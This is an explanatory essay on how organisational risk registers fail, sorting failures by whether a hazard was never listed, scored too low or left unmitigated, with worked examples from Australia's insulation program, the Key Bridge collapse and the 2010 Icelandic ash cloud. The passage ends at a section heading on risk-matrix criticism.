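# Absent, underscored or unmitigated: how risk registers failed before disasters, and which failures an audit of an AI developer can detect

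## What a risk register records and the three ways it can fail

A risk register is a maintained list of the hazards an organisation faces. For each hazard it gives a likelihood, a severity, the mitigations (actions or safeguards meant to lower either) and an owner, who answers for the entry. Governments, companies, hospitals, building projects and chemical plants keep registers, mostly because money and attention for safety are limited. A register lets the people who allocate them compare hazards as different as a flood, a fire and a data breach.

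Many organisations have suffered disasters that their risk registers should have helped to prevent. Some had not recorded the hazard. Others had recorded it but rated it too low, or had rated it accurately but not paid for the listed remedy. What an outsider could have discovered beforehand varies considerably from case to case. This now matters to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom publish assessments of the catastrophic risks their systems pose and let outsiders review those assessments.

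### One entry, column by column

Take an invented hospital beside a river, with its main switchboard and emergency generators in the basement. Its register contains this entry:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | River flood |
| Scenario | After days of rain the river overtops its bank, water fills the basement and ruins the switchboard and generators, and intensive care loses power |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5 (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 in any year) |
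| Severity | 5 out of 5 (several deaths) |
| Score | 15 (3 × 5) |
| Mitigation | Move the switchboard and generators to the second floor |
| Owner | Director of estates |
| Residual risk | 6 (3 × 2), once the move is complete |

Most of these columns have an official definition in ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. A hazard is a "source of potential harm", which here is the flood. The scenario is one path from the flood to patients' deaths. Another is that water cuts the access road and strands the ambulances while the basement stays dry. ISO defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", and a note adds that this includes sources, events, causes and potential consequences. A register that says only "flood"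 has therefore only begun to identify the risk.

ISO defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", which can be expressed in words or numbers. Suppose the hospital's engineers put the chance of a flood at 1 in 50 a year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one flood is then 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Severity corresponds to what ISO calls consequences, and the score corresponds to its "level of risk", which combines consequences with likelihood. The standard does not say how to combine them. A common convention, which has known flaws, is to rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers.

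A score leads to action only when somebody compares it with a threshold, which ISO includes in the "risk criteria". If the hospital's board pays for mitigation at 12 or above, the flood qualifies. If the engineers had judged it a 1-in-200 event, its likelihood would have dropped one band to 2 and its score would have been 10. The generators would then have stayed in the basement even though everyone had followed procedure.

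A risk's owner is the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk", but organisations tend to forget the authority. A director of estates, for example, may be accountable for a flood but lack the authority to approve the cost of relocating.

Residual risk is what remains after treatment. Moving the generators does not make the river less likely to flood, so the likelihood stays at 3, but patients keep their power, so the severity falls to 2. ISO notes that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified. These two points explain many disasters. The 6 in the last row is a forecast until someone moves the generators, and it remains untested until someone runs them under load.

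### Documents that serve as registers

ISO's vocabulary has no entry for the register itself, and the same contents turn up under several names.

For a national risk assessment, officials choose a scenario for each hazard, such as a pandemic, a coastal flood or the loss of the electricity grid, and rate it so that ministers can decide what to prepare for. The British government publishes a version of its assessment as the National Risk Register. Some national exercises do little more than rank hazards. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) quotes a newspaper story from December 2001, according to which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had ranked damage to New Orleans among the country's three most likely and most catastrophic disasters. Such a ranking covers likelihood and severity, as a register does, but assigns no mitigation or owner.

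A corporate risk register covers everything that might disrupt one organisation's plans, so a hospital's register might list a flood alongside a shortage of nurses and a lawsuit. A project register lists only what could delay or spoil a single project, such as building a new wing, and it usually closes when the project ends. Someone must then transfer any remaining hazards to the corporate register.

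Engineering hazard analysis works at the level of a plant or a product. *Inadequate hazard identification*, a training page from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes it as identifying the hazards at a facility and evaluating the accident scenarios that could follow. If the hazards are poorly identified, the risk assessment is incomplete. Identifying a hazard early in a project also makes controls easier and cheaper to install.

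These documents do not all define "risk" in the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two families of standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A corporate register that follows ISO 31000 may rate the flood by repair bills and lost income as well as deaths, while a hazard analysis that follows Guide 51 rates it by harm to patients. The two documents can therefore give the same flood different severity ratings without either being wrong.

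A risk can also appear in one document and be missing from another. Suppose the national assessment and the engineers' file on a hospital's basement both list a flood, but the board's register omits it. Whether the hospital had listed the flood then depends on which document you check. To explain a failure to act, the most informative document is usually the one given to the people who could have paid for the mitigation. That document is harder to identify at AI developers, because they spread the contents of a register over safety frameworks (policies on which catastrophic risks they track), risk reports and other papers.

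### The first step that broke

Getting from a hazard to a working safeguard takes five steps. Someone lists the hazard, someone scores it, and those in charge decide whether the score calls for action. Someone then funds and completes the mitigation, and afterwards someone checks that it works and that the entry is still true. The formal stages in the standards are similar. Ziosi and colleagues list planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and review throughout. Planning comes before the list and sets its scope. If the hospital's planners limit the register to events on its own site, they exclude a burst dam upstream before anyone starts looking for hazards.

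The type of a failure is the first of the five steps that broke.

A hazard is classed as Absent if it was not listed in the register when the disaster happened. This includes a flood at a hospital that had never listed flooding, and one at a hospital where a manager had deleted the entry after ten years without a flood.

If the hospital listed the flood but gave it too low a likelihood or severity, the hazard was Underscored, which here means "scored too low", not "emphasized". The 10 that should have been a 15 is an example.

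A hazard was Unmitigated if the register listed and scored it correctly but harm occurred because the mitigation was missing or did not work. The board may have refused to fund it. The builders may have moved the generators but put off moving the switchboard until the next financial year, or moved the generators upstairs but left their fuel pump in the basement. Unmitigated covers the last three steps (decide, fund and check), so it is the broadest and most varied of the three types.

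We classify a disaster by the first step that broke, even if several did, because each step depends on the one before it. Nobody scores a hazard that is not on the list, and nobody funds a mitigation for a hazard with a trivial score. Counting every broken step would make nearly all disasters Unmitigated, which would be true but useless. However, the rule omits information about later steps, so an organisation that repairs its list may find that its funding process had also been broken.

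A hazard counts as Underscored only if evidence available at the time, such as old flood marks or a neighbour's insurance claim, pointed to a higher score. The disaster alone does not show this, because a flood correctly rated at 1 in 50 per year still has a 2% chance of arriving next year. Hindsight can also distort how we judge decisions. ISO recognises "risk acceptance", an informed decision to take a particular risk, and a board that accepts a correctly scored flood risk and is then flooded may have chosen reasonably and been unlucky. The case still belongs under Unmitigated, but that label describes what happened and does not imply that anyone was at fault.

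Underscored and Unmitigated can also be confused when the residual-risk score is too low. Suppose the hospital scored the flood risk at 15 before mitigation, moved the generators and lowered the score to 6, but the generators would not start during the flood. This case is Unmitigated, even though the 6 was too low, because the hospital judged the river correctly and the safeguard failed. Telling the two apart requires both scores. If a register records only the score after mitigation, a reader can't tell whether the safeguard failed or the hazard was underestimated.

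### Predictable surprises

The three types come from older attempts to explain why people fail to act on what they know. The best known is *Predictable Surprises*, a 2004 book by Max Bazerman of Harvard University and Michael Watkins. Bazerman's 2006 article *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* repeats their definition of a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it and its consequences.

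Leaders need not foresee the details of a disaster to have reason to act. Bazerman concedes that before September 11, 2001, no one in the US government knew that terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. But officials knew that hijackers had tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and that a plot to hijack eleven American airliners had failed in 1995. Government reports had also described the lax screening at US airports. In a risk register's terms, officials had identified the hazard but not the exact scenario. Bazerman thinks the hazard was enough to require action, and he estimates that sealing every cockpit door in advance would have cost about $1 billion.

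Irons takes four traits of such events from the book. Leaders know that the problem exists and will not solve itself. Members of the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it costs a lot now, for a benefit that is uncertain and comes later. People prefer the status quo while it still functions, and small groups defend their own interests in it. The third trait fits the hospital's generators well, because the hospital would certainly have to pay for the work, and success would mean that nothing happened. Bazerman adds that leaders are unlikely to earn any reward for averting a disaster the public never knew was possible.

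Bazerman and Watkins argue that leaders have three tasks in avoiding such surprises: recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. The chapter titles, as listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, describe these as identifying emerging threats earlier, focusing on the right problems, and building support for preventative action. Failing at any one of these tasks is enough for disaster.

The resemblance to Absent, Underscored and Unmitigated is loose. Recognition comes closest to listing a hazard in the register, but a predictable surprise, by definition, involves a hazard that leaders had the information to see, while Absent also covers hazards that nobody could have known about. People can also recognize a hazard without writing it down. Every porter in the hospital may know that the basement floods even though it isn't in the register.

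A failure of prioritisation can be Underscored, if someone scored the hazard too low, or Unmitigated, if the score was correct but something more urgent came first. Bazerman's own example, climate change, would count as Unmitigated if it had been on a risk register. By 2005, he argues, scientists agreed so strongly about the size of the problem that a failure to recognise it could hardly be the obstacle; governments put it behind shorter-term concerns, and industry lobbying helped to keep it there.

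Mobilisation is narrower than Unmitigated. It fails when nobody gathers the resources, whereas Unmitigated also covers a safeguard that exists but does not hold. In New Orleans, the US Army Corps of Engineers had built levees, but the lead investigator for the state of Louisiana testified, as Irons reports, that the Corps had built the levee at one canal with too little regard for the weak soil beneath it. Mobilisation describes this failure poorly because the resources had been gathered.

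Another reason to define the types by a document instead of by what leaders had in mind is that people often cannot say what they had in mind. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman remarked that when the question is whether someone failed to notice or noticed and did not act, "the answer's often somewhere in the middle". Busy people see something odd, suspect that the truth would be unwelcome, and do not look further. A dated register cannot show what such a person half-knew, but it does show whether the risk was entered and what score it was given.

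MIT Sloan's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* also divides failures into three kinds. At Enron, people misread the signals because these seemed to confirm what the organisation already believed. At Barings Bank, people noticed the signals but did not act. In the recall of Firestone tyres from Ford Explorers, no one had all the information. This last kind does not fit neatly into any of the three types of register failure, because it is a cause and the types classify results. Scattered information could leave a hazard off the register or give it too low a score, depending on which part reached the person filling it in.

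### Risk governance deficits

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent organisation based in Geneva, describes 23 recurring weaknesses in how organisations handle risk in *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009). Ten are in assessing risks (numbered A1 to A10) and thirteen are in managing them (B1 to B13). A deficit may be something missing from the process, or an action that people did not take or that failed. A shorter policy brief, IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), pairs the assessment deficits with questions organisations can ask themselves, such as whether adequate factual knowledge is available (A2).

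About half of the deficits have a fairly natural place among the three types:

| Type | First step that broke | Bazerman and Watkins's task | Nearest governance deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | List | Recognition | Missed early signals (A1); failure to reassess a system that is changing (A8); failure to imagine events outside accepted paradigms (A10) |
| Underscored | Score | Prioritisation, in part | Poor knowledge of probabilities and consequences (A2); biased or selective information (A6); failure to grasp a complex system (A7); too much or too little reliance on models (A9) |
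| Unmitigated | Decide, fund or check | Prioritisation, in part; mobilisation | Weak implementation and enforcement (B5); short-term pressures against long-term risks (B7); lack of organisational capacity (B9); dispersed responsibilities (B10) |

The table's placement of deficits is approximate. For example, missed early signals can just as easily leave an old hazard with an outdated score. The table omits several other deficits that concern fairness or legitimacy, because a register can be complete, accurate and fully funded despite them. These include failing to consult the people a risk affects (A4) and failing to weigh how benefits and burdens fall on different groups (B4).

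IRGC also counts over-reaction as a deficit. Its report gives the example of saccharin, a sweetener that the US Food and Drug Administration sought to ban after huge doses gave rodents bladder tumours. Later evidence showed that those tests were not relevant to people. The three types don't cover a hazard that was scored too high, because that error doesn't lead directly to a disaster, though it may do so indirectly. On its *Risk Governance Deficits* project page, IRGC warns against focusing too much on high-profile risks and neglecting less visible ones, especially "fat tail" risks, where extreme outcomes are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest. For example, if the hospital spends its budget on a data-breach risk that was scored too high, it may have no money left to prepare for the flood, which would then be Unmitigated.

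The largest difference is that IRGC lets one risk have several linked deficits, while the first-broken-step rule assigns each disaster one type. IRGC's worked example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in Britain. The disease was new in 1986, and assessors lacked the knowledge to judge it (A2). Expert groups could say only that harm to human health was "unlikely", and the authorities turned that uncertain finding into repeated assurances that British beef was safe (A6). The government delayed a ban on certain animal feed by five weeks and enforced a ban on cattle offal in human food very laxly (B5). The health and agriculture ministries communicated slowly or not at all (B10). The crisis had cost the government an estimated £4.4 billion by 2001, and the human form of the disease had killed 165 people by September 2009.

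Sorting by the first step that failed puts the danger to human health from BSE in the Underscored category, because experts had identified it but officials treated an unlikely danger as no danger. That seems right, but it leaves out the lax enforcement, which would have led to deaths even with a better estimate. The same danger would have counted as Absent at the start of the epidemic, before anyone had described the disease.

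Even careful authors can classify the same disaster differently. For September 11, Bazerman blames a failure of prioritisation under President Clinton, because Vice President Gore's commission on aviation security had already recognised the threat, and then a failure of recognition under President Bush. IRGC uses the same attacks to illustrate its deficit of imagination, because officials had warnings but did not take them seriously, still expecting hijackers to want to negotiate. Both accounts are plausible, and they conflict less than they appear to if one checks which risks each office had written down at each date and how it had rated them.

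### What each type leaves behind for an auditor

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO 31073 defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence", and the evidence differs by type of failure. An Absent hazard is not in the register, so the auditor has to look for it in incident logs, other organisations' registers, or a reference list, which is a list of hazards drawn up independently of the register. An Underscored hazard has a score in the register and, if the hospital kept good notes, the reasons for it. The auditor can redo the estimate from the flood records and ask who chose a 2 over a 3, though the answer may come down to one expert's judgement against another's. For an Unmitigated hazard, the register lists a control, and the auditor can check whether it exists by asking for the invoice and looking for the generators on the second floor.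 The auditor can also run a control test, which here means having someone cut the mains supply to see whether the generators start.

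## Hazards that were never listed

If the hospital's register has no entry for floods, an auditor can't tell from the register why. The staff may never have thought of a flood, or the board may have debated the risk and removed it. The remedy depends on which of these happened, so "Absent" needs an exact definition and subcategories.

### What counts as absent

A hazard is Absent if, on the day of the disaster, the register held no entry that covered it. It can be unclear what an entry covers, since "severe weather" might or might not include a flood. A practical test is whether the mitigations under the entry could have reduced the harm that occurred. If a hospital floods and its plan for severe weather consists of road grit and spare blankets, the flood is Absent. The test is harder to apply when a register contains the hazard but not the scenario that happened, as with a coronavirus pandemic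 or an overfilled refinery tower.

Hazards go missing in four ways:

- Unimagined: nobody had thought of the hazard, inside the organisation or outside it.
- Known elsewhere: other people knew of the hazard but the register's authors did not. The insurer across the road has flood maps, and the hospital never asked to see them.
- Removed: the authors considered the hazard and took it out, or decided not to put it in.
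- Out of scope: the register's own rules kept the hazard off it, however likely it was, as with the dam upstream of the hospital.

A case can belong to two of these, for instance when someone removes an entry because they have decided it is out of scope.

The risk researcher Terje Aven sorts surprises in a similar way. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. Such an event may be an unknown unknown, an "unknown known" that other people know about but "we" do not, or something people have judged so improbable that they do not believe it will happen.

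Unknown unknowns match Unimagined hazards, and unknown knowns match hazards Known elsewhere. Aven's improbable events only partly overlap with Removed hazards. People may keep a hazard they think negligible on the register with the lowest possible likelihood, in which case any error is Underscored. They also delete hazards they consider credible, to keep the list short or because they think the hazard is somebody else's job. Out of scope has no counterpart in Aven's scheme, because such an event need not surprise anyone. For example, the town council may hold a drill for the dam every year.

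Haugen and Vinnem (2015) argue in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen* that the term "black swan" should cover only unknown unknowns, because the wider use leads to poor risk management. The Norwegian oil industry adopted the wider sense anyway, and Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, to which Aven was a key contributor, applies the term even to events that people had ignored. Haugen and Vinnem have a point about the label, because many readers will take "black swan" to mean that nobody could have known, and a hospital that never looked at its neighbour's flood maps cannot claim that. Aven's division is still useful because it makes an investigator ask whose knowledge was missing.

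### The Home Insulation Program

On 3 February 2009, Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced that the federal government would pay for home insulation as part of an economic stimulus. The full Home Insulation Program began on 1 July, according to *Issues relating to program design and administration*, a chapter from an Australian Senate inquiry. Officials therefore had five months to design it.

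Some installers laid sheets of aluminium foil in the roof space and fixed them with metal staples. *Other issues affecting program outcomes*, another chapter from the Parliament of Australia's inquiry, explains that old wiring may have worn sheaths or exposed connections, and that a staple can pierce an intact cable. Foil conducts electricity, so one badly placed staple can make the whole sheet live.

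Matthew Fuller, a 25-year-old installer, was electrocuted in October 2009. By the time the government ended the insulation program on 19 February 2010, four young men had died, three by electrocution and one from heat exhaustion. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* also reports 224 house fires. The national audit office, ANAO, reports an estimated cost of $85 million for safety inspections of some 50,000 homes with foil insulation, and officials arranged inspections of at least 150,000 homes with other materials.

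Ian Hanger's 2014 royal commission report on the program gave much attention to the risk register. Consultants from the law firm Minter Ellison had worked on the register, and it influenced decisions up to the level of ministers. According to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, the 20-page register did not mention the risks to installers until Fuller's death.

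But someone had already written those risks down. SBS's *Risk to insulation installers rated low* reports evidence to the commission that David Hoitink, a legal adviser to the program, sent the environment department a risk plan before the rollout. The plan rated the injury or death of an installer as "less than unlikely", and as less likely than an installer injuring or killing someone else. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *HIP Royal Commission* summarises Hanger as finding that the people managing the register had "purposely dropped" worker deaths from it. If that summary is right, the hazard was Removed. Even if it is wrong, Hoitink's plan shows that the hazard was not Unimagined.

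Margaret Coaldrake, one of the Minter Ellison consultants, explained the gap to the commission by saying that the project had concentrated on risks to the Commonwealth (the federal government) "because the Commonwealth cannot manage a risk for someone else". On this view, an installer's death belonged on the employer's register, which makes the hazard Out of scope as well as Removed. Hanger called the view flawed, because the Commonwealth's own risk included the safety of citizens who worked in its program. In another passage, which SafetyAtWorkBlog quotes, he described it as "grossly negligent" to encourage inexperienced young people to lay conductive material where the wiring might be defective.

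Independent Australia's *HIP Royal Commission submission part 4*, a partisan document, dates a register entry for unsafe or badly installed products that lead to fire, damage, injury or death to 31 July 2009, before Fuller died. This seems to conflict with The Conversation, but the entry may have been about the people living in the houses, in which case the two accounts are consistent. The entry probably fails the coverage test too, since inspecting finished work to protect a family from fire happens too late to protect the installer.

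A search for accidents involving the same product could have helped put installers on the list and keep them there. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, foil had been linked to deaths in New Zealand, yet officials did not at first consider it a dangerous choice. Two of those officials had been given two days to cost the whole program. Other warnings arrived without a search. Tasmanian Times reported the Queensland coroner's finding that the state's Building Services Authority had sent specific warnings to the prime minister's department and that the government had not responded to them. Even without these warnings, the consultants could have asked who might get hurt at each step of the job, which was ordinary workplace safety practice by 2009.

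Listing the hazard might not have saved the four men. Hoitink's rating would have given it a low score, and a department in such a hurry could easily have left that score unchanged, which would have made this an Underscored case.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and propulsion in Baltimore's harbour and struck a main pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main span collapsed, killing six construction workers. Nearly 50,000 tons of debris blocked the channel for more than two months, according to ENR's *NTSB calls Key Bridge collapse preventable*.

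A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings on the bridge's vulnerability in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). The findings centre on a calculation that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had not made. It estimates the probability that a ship will bring the bridge down in a given year, called the annual frequency of collapse. The method comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) and, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, was a response to the 1980 Sunshine Skyway Bridge disaster in Tampa.

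In outline, engineers multiply five numbers:

frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships of a given type that pass in a year. PA is the chance that a passing ship goes off course, PG the chance that such a ship hits a particular pier, and PC the chance that the hit brings down the bridge. PF is 1 for an unprotected pier and smaller for one behind barriers. The engineers repeat the calculation for each pier and type of ship and add up the results. According to the trade publication Automotive Logistics, the data they need include the ships' speeds and loading, the bridge's geometry and any pier protection.

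Suppose that 1,500 large ships pass a bridge each year, 1 in 10,000 goes off course, 5% of those hit a pier, and 40% of the hits bring the bridge down. With no barriers to protect the piers, the last factor is 1, and the annual risk of collapse is 1,500 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.003, or about 1 in 333.

AASHTO limits the yearly risk of collapse for critical or essential bridges to 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. When NTSB calculated the risk for the Key Bridge using recent traffic, the result was almost 30 times the limit, or just under 0.003, which is close to the invented example. At a constant yearly risk of 0.003, the chance of collapse over thirty years is between 8 and 9%, compared with 0.3% for a bridge exactly at the limit. To reach the limit with barriers alone, the Authority would have needed barriers that stopped about 29 out of every 30 strikes capable of destroying the bridge.

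Nobody was required to assess the Key Bridge's risk of collapse from a ship collision. The bridge opened in 1977, and its designers followed AASHTO's 1969 specifications, which left out ship collisions. AASHTO issued guidance on collisions in 1991. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Could Have Reduced Risk of Key Bridge Collapse* (2025) reports that since 1994 the Federal Highway Administration has required designers of new bridges to minimise the risk of a catastrophic collapse from a ship collision. AASHTO recommended assessing older bridges, but the federal requirement did not cover them. The Key Bridge was therefore Out of scope, and it remained so as ships grew larger, particularly after the Panama Canal's expansion in 2016. NTSB identified 68 other bridges that were older than the guidance and had no current assessment. In a letter to the Federal Highway Administration, it named the owners'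 lack of awareness of the risk as a separate safety issue.

Classifying the Key Bridge as Absent assumes that the Authority never listed ship collision as a hazard. The NTSB found that a calculation was missing, but somebody at the Authority may well have listed "ship collision" without scoring it. If so, the first failure was in the scoring, and the case would fit better under Underscored.

Either way, the procedure that would have exposed the risk had existed for 33 years and required no imagination. The Authority could also have required the calculation to be repeated whenever the traffic changed. But the result might not have alarmed readers of a general-purpose register. If each of the hospital's likelihood bands is a tenth of the one above it, a risk of 0.003 a year rates a 2. With a severity of 5, it scores 10, too low for the hospital's board to pay for mitigation. AASHTO's fixed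 limit is much stricter about rare events that kill people.

### The 2010 ash cloud

In April 2010 an ash cloud from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed the airspace over Britain and many other parts of Europe for about a week. The disruption led to more than 100,000 cancelled flights, stranded around 10 million passengers and cost the European Union €5 billion to €10 billion, according to a text by the policy institute Chatham House carried by WiredGov.

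Britain had a well-developed system for listing hazards. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013) describes how officials each year draw up the National Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public register. They ask experts inside and outside government which accidents, natural events and attacks are reasonably likely in the next five years and could do significant harm in the UK. About 80 types of event qualified in the 2013 edition, and about 40 more went on a reserve list because they might qualify later. The rules excluded events overseas unless they directly affected the UK, and officials had considered and rejected asteroid strikes on populated areas and significant British earthquakes.

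Officials had considered the ash cloud's hazard, at least in a general form, and dropped it. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, told a Commons debate that the risk of disruption to aviation from natural hazards had been removed from the National Risk Assessment in 2009, a year before the eruption, and that he had not found anyone who would admit responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011). According to the committee's summary, this happened despite warnings from earth scientists (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). The committee received no explanation and thought that communication might have broken down (Smulian, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, 2011).

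The deleted entry covered more than volcanic ash, and whoever deleted it may not have been thinking of Iceland. *Emergency plans 'need scientists'* quotes Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying that the government had not expected ash, and that the hazard should probably have been on the register given how often Icelandic volcanoes erupt. The hazard therefore counts as Removed, and possibly also as Known elsewhere.

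Plenty of people knew about the hazard. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) cites a British Airways flight that narrowly escaped disaster after an eruption in Indonesia in 1982. Some of the scientists the society represents had been warning the government about Iceland for years and felt that it took little notice. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told the committee that the eruption was no great surprise to volcanologists. The Survey's job included advising the government on natural hazards, so the missing knowledge was already inside the public sector. The armed forces had some of it too. Miller remembered that, years earlier, a Royal Navy helicopter pilot had refused to fly closer to the erupting volcano on Montserrat because dust in the engines would bring the aircraft down.

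The deletion is hard to justify by the likelihood of an eruption. The Department for Transport's *Volcanic eruptions* (2025) gives a 20% chance of an ash plume over northern Europe in any ten years. Assuming a steady rate, the chance over the register's five-year period is 1 − √0.8, or nearly 11%. That estimate dates from long after the eruption, but it is consistent with the 2013 register, which put the chance of an explosive eruption between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2.

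Officials could have kept the hazard on the list by telephoning the British Geological Survey before they deleted the entry. Beddington, the chief scientific adviser, was another obvious person to ask, but he had no formal role in approving the assessment. The committee recommended that nobody sign off the assessment until the adviser was satisfied with the science. Miller suggested a simpler safeguard, letting outsiders see what had been deleted. Miller was certain that earth scientists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had known of the deletion. Secrecy about a register makes this kind of correction difficult, and much of the British assessment was classified for reasons unrelated to volcanoes.

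After the eruption, the government did most of this. The minister responsible, Francis Maude, promised an independent scientific advice group in time for the 2012 assessment. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* lists two volcanic hazards added in 2012, an ash-rich eruption and a gas-rich one. By 2013, the gas-rich eruption was among the country's highest-priority risks.

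Private companies had done little better than the government. Half of those seriously affected by the closure told Chatham House that it had not been on their risk registers. Most of the others had planned for a closure of a week at most.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen them

A register can list a hazard without anyone knowing the details of how it will occur. People who have left a hazard off often say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it, which may be true of those details. No one at the Maryland Transportation Authority could have known that the Dali would lose power on that particular night. But AASHTO's formula does not require anyone to know why a ship will go off course, only how often ships do. Bazerman made the same point about the attacks of September 11.

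The defence fails in all three cases when applied to the hazard itself. Foil insulation had been linked to deaths in New Zealand before Australia paid people to install it, engineers had been able to calculate collision risks for decades, and the near-disaster over Indonesia happened 28 years before the ash cloud. Coaldrake did not really use the defence, since her argument was about whose risk it was.

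A more reasonable version is that officials hear far too many warnings and can pick out the right one only in hindsight. Miller, who was hardly sympathetic to the government on this subject, mentioned receiving letters about physically impossible dangers. Maude pointed out that preparing for wildly implausible events costs money and disrupts people's lives. Both are right, but this is mostly a reason to be careful about funding mitigations. Adding a line to a reserve list, with a rough likelihood and a date for the next review, takes very little effort, though each entry needs some attention and a register with a thousand entries would be nearly as useless as one with ten.

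These three disasters cannot show how often the defence is sound, because investigators looked for earlier knowledge in each case and found it. After the eruption, a panel of outside experts considered such risks more broadly for the British government in the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*. The panel thought that consulting a wide range of experts in a structured way could identify most rare but severe risks. It also recommended attention to near misses, and described "red teaming", in which a group looks for an organisation's weaknesses as an adversary would. "Most" was the panel's opinion rather than a count, and estimating how many hazards a list has missed is a separate problem.

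The panel acknowledged that experts avoid scenarios outside their comfort zones and dismiss ideas that their colleagues would find improbable, and that some risks fall between disciplines. Sometimes the whole field is wrong, as it was before the 2011 earthquake in Japan. According to the review, specialists had not thought an earthquake of that magnitude possible on that segment of the fault. Anyone who had consulted all of them for a risk register would still have listed too small an earthquake, and could not fairly be blamed for it.

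Organisations can prepare for some unlisted hazards by planning for their consequences. The Cabinet Office observed in 2013 that a large flood and a chemical attack would both displace many people, so shelters planned for one would serve for the other. Similarly, generators on the hospital's second floor would keep intensive care running through a burst water main that nobody had listed.

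## Hazards listed with too low a likelihood or severity

A listed hazard still needs a score high enough for somebody to act on it, and David Hoitink probably rated the death of an insulation installer too low for that. Most low scores are correct, though, and a register that scored every hazard 20 would not help anyone choose what to fund. It is easier to find evidence that a hazard was Underscored if we know how it got its low score, because different mistakes leave different traces.

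### How a score comes out too low

The simplest mistake is a wrong likelihood. The hospital's staff may rate a flood's likelihood 2 because none of them remembers one. Some scales encourage this by basing likelihood on past experience. BP America's corporate risk matrix for 2016 defined some levels by whether an event had been seen in the industry or in BP. Such a rule is quick to apply and spares people from inventing probabilities, but years without a rare event are little evidence of how likely it is.

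Severity can be too low because the assessors chose too mild a worst case. The hospital might choose a flood in which the river rises slowly and the staff have a day to move their patients. British planners did this when they assumed that a new infectious disease would kill about 200 people. The top score on the severity scale can also be set too low. If a 5 means "several deaths", a flood that kills six people and one that kills 300 get the same score.

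Assessors may also score a hazard too low because they assume that a mitigation will work. Suppose the hospital gives the flood a severity of 2 from the start, because nurses will carry batteries to every ventilator within minutes. Unlike with the generators that failed to start, nobody has scored the flood without the safeguard, so the board doesn't learn that there is anything to pay for. If fire drills had already shown that the nurses needed half an hour, the flood was Underscored.

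Finally, someone may file the harm under the wrong category. Many registers have separate severity scales for injury, money, delay and reputation. If the director of estates files the flood under "property", its severity is based on the price of a new switchboard. Even if that price is accurate, the rating leaves out the harm to patients in intensive care.

### Ranking errors in a scoring grid

A score can mislead even when the people filling in the register have followed its scales exactly. Compare two invented hazards in a national register:

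| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths each time it happens | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency | Once in 10 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Likelihood | 4 | 1 |
| Severity | 2 | 5 |
| Score | 8 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 10 |

A ranks above B, although B can be expected to kill ten times as many people per year. The first of the grid's two errors is that it multiplies the scores. Each step on these scales stands for a tenfold change, so the steps behave like logarithms and should be added. Adding gives both hazards a 6, which is better but still ranks B too low.

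The second error is that the severity scale stops at 5. Ten deaths rate a 2, 100 a 3, 1,000 a 4 and 10,000 a 5, but B belongs at 6. With B at 6, adding likelihood and severity gives 6 for A and 7 for B, and the one-step difference correctly represents a factor of ten. Extending the scale but still multiplying the ratings would not be enough, because B would score 1 × 6 = 6, which is less than A's 8.

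The hospital also multiplies likelihood by severity, so a hazard with a likelihood of 2 can't score more than 10, which is below the board's threshold for funding mitigation. This means the board never pays to mitigate a hazard less likely than 1 in 100 a year, however many people it would kill, and probably nobody on the board knows this.

A ranking can reasonably be based on something other than expected deaths. A minister might put A first because the estimate for B is so uncertain, or B first because a country recovers more easily from many small accidents than from one enormous one. The minister can state these reasons and others can dispute them, whereas the grid put A first because of how its designer numbered the rows.

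### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

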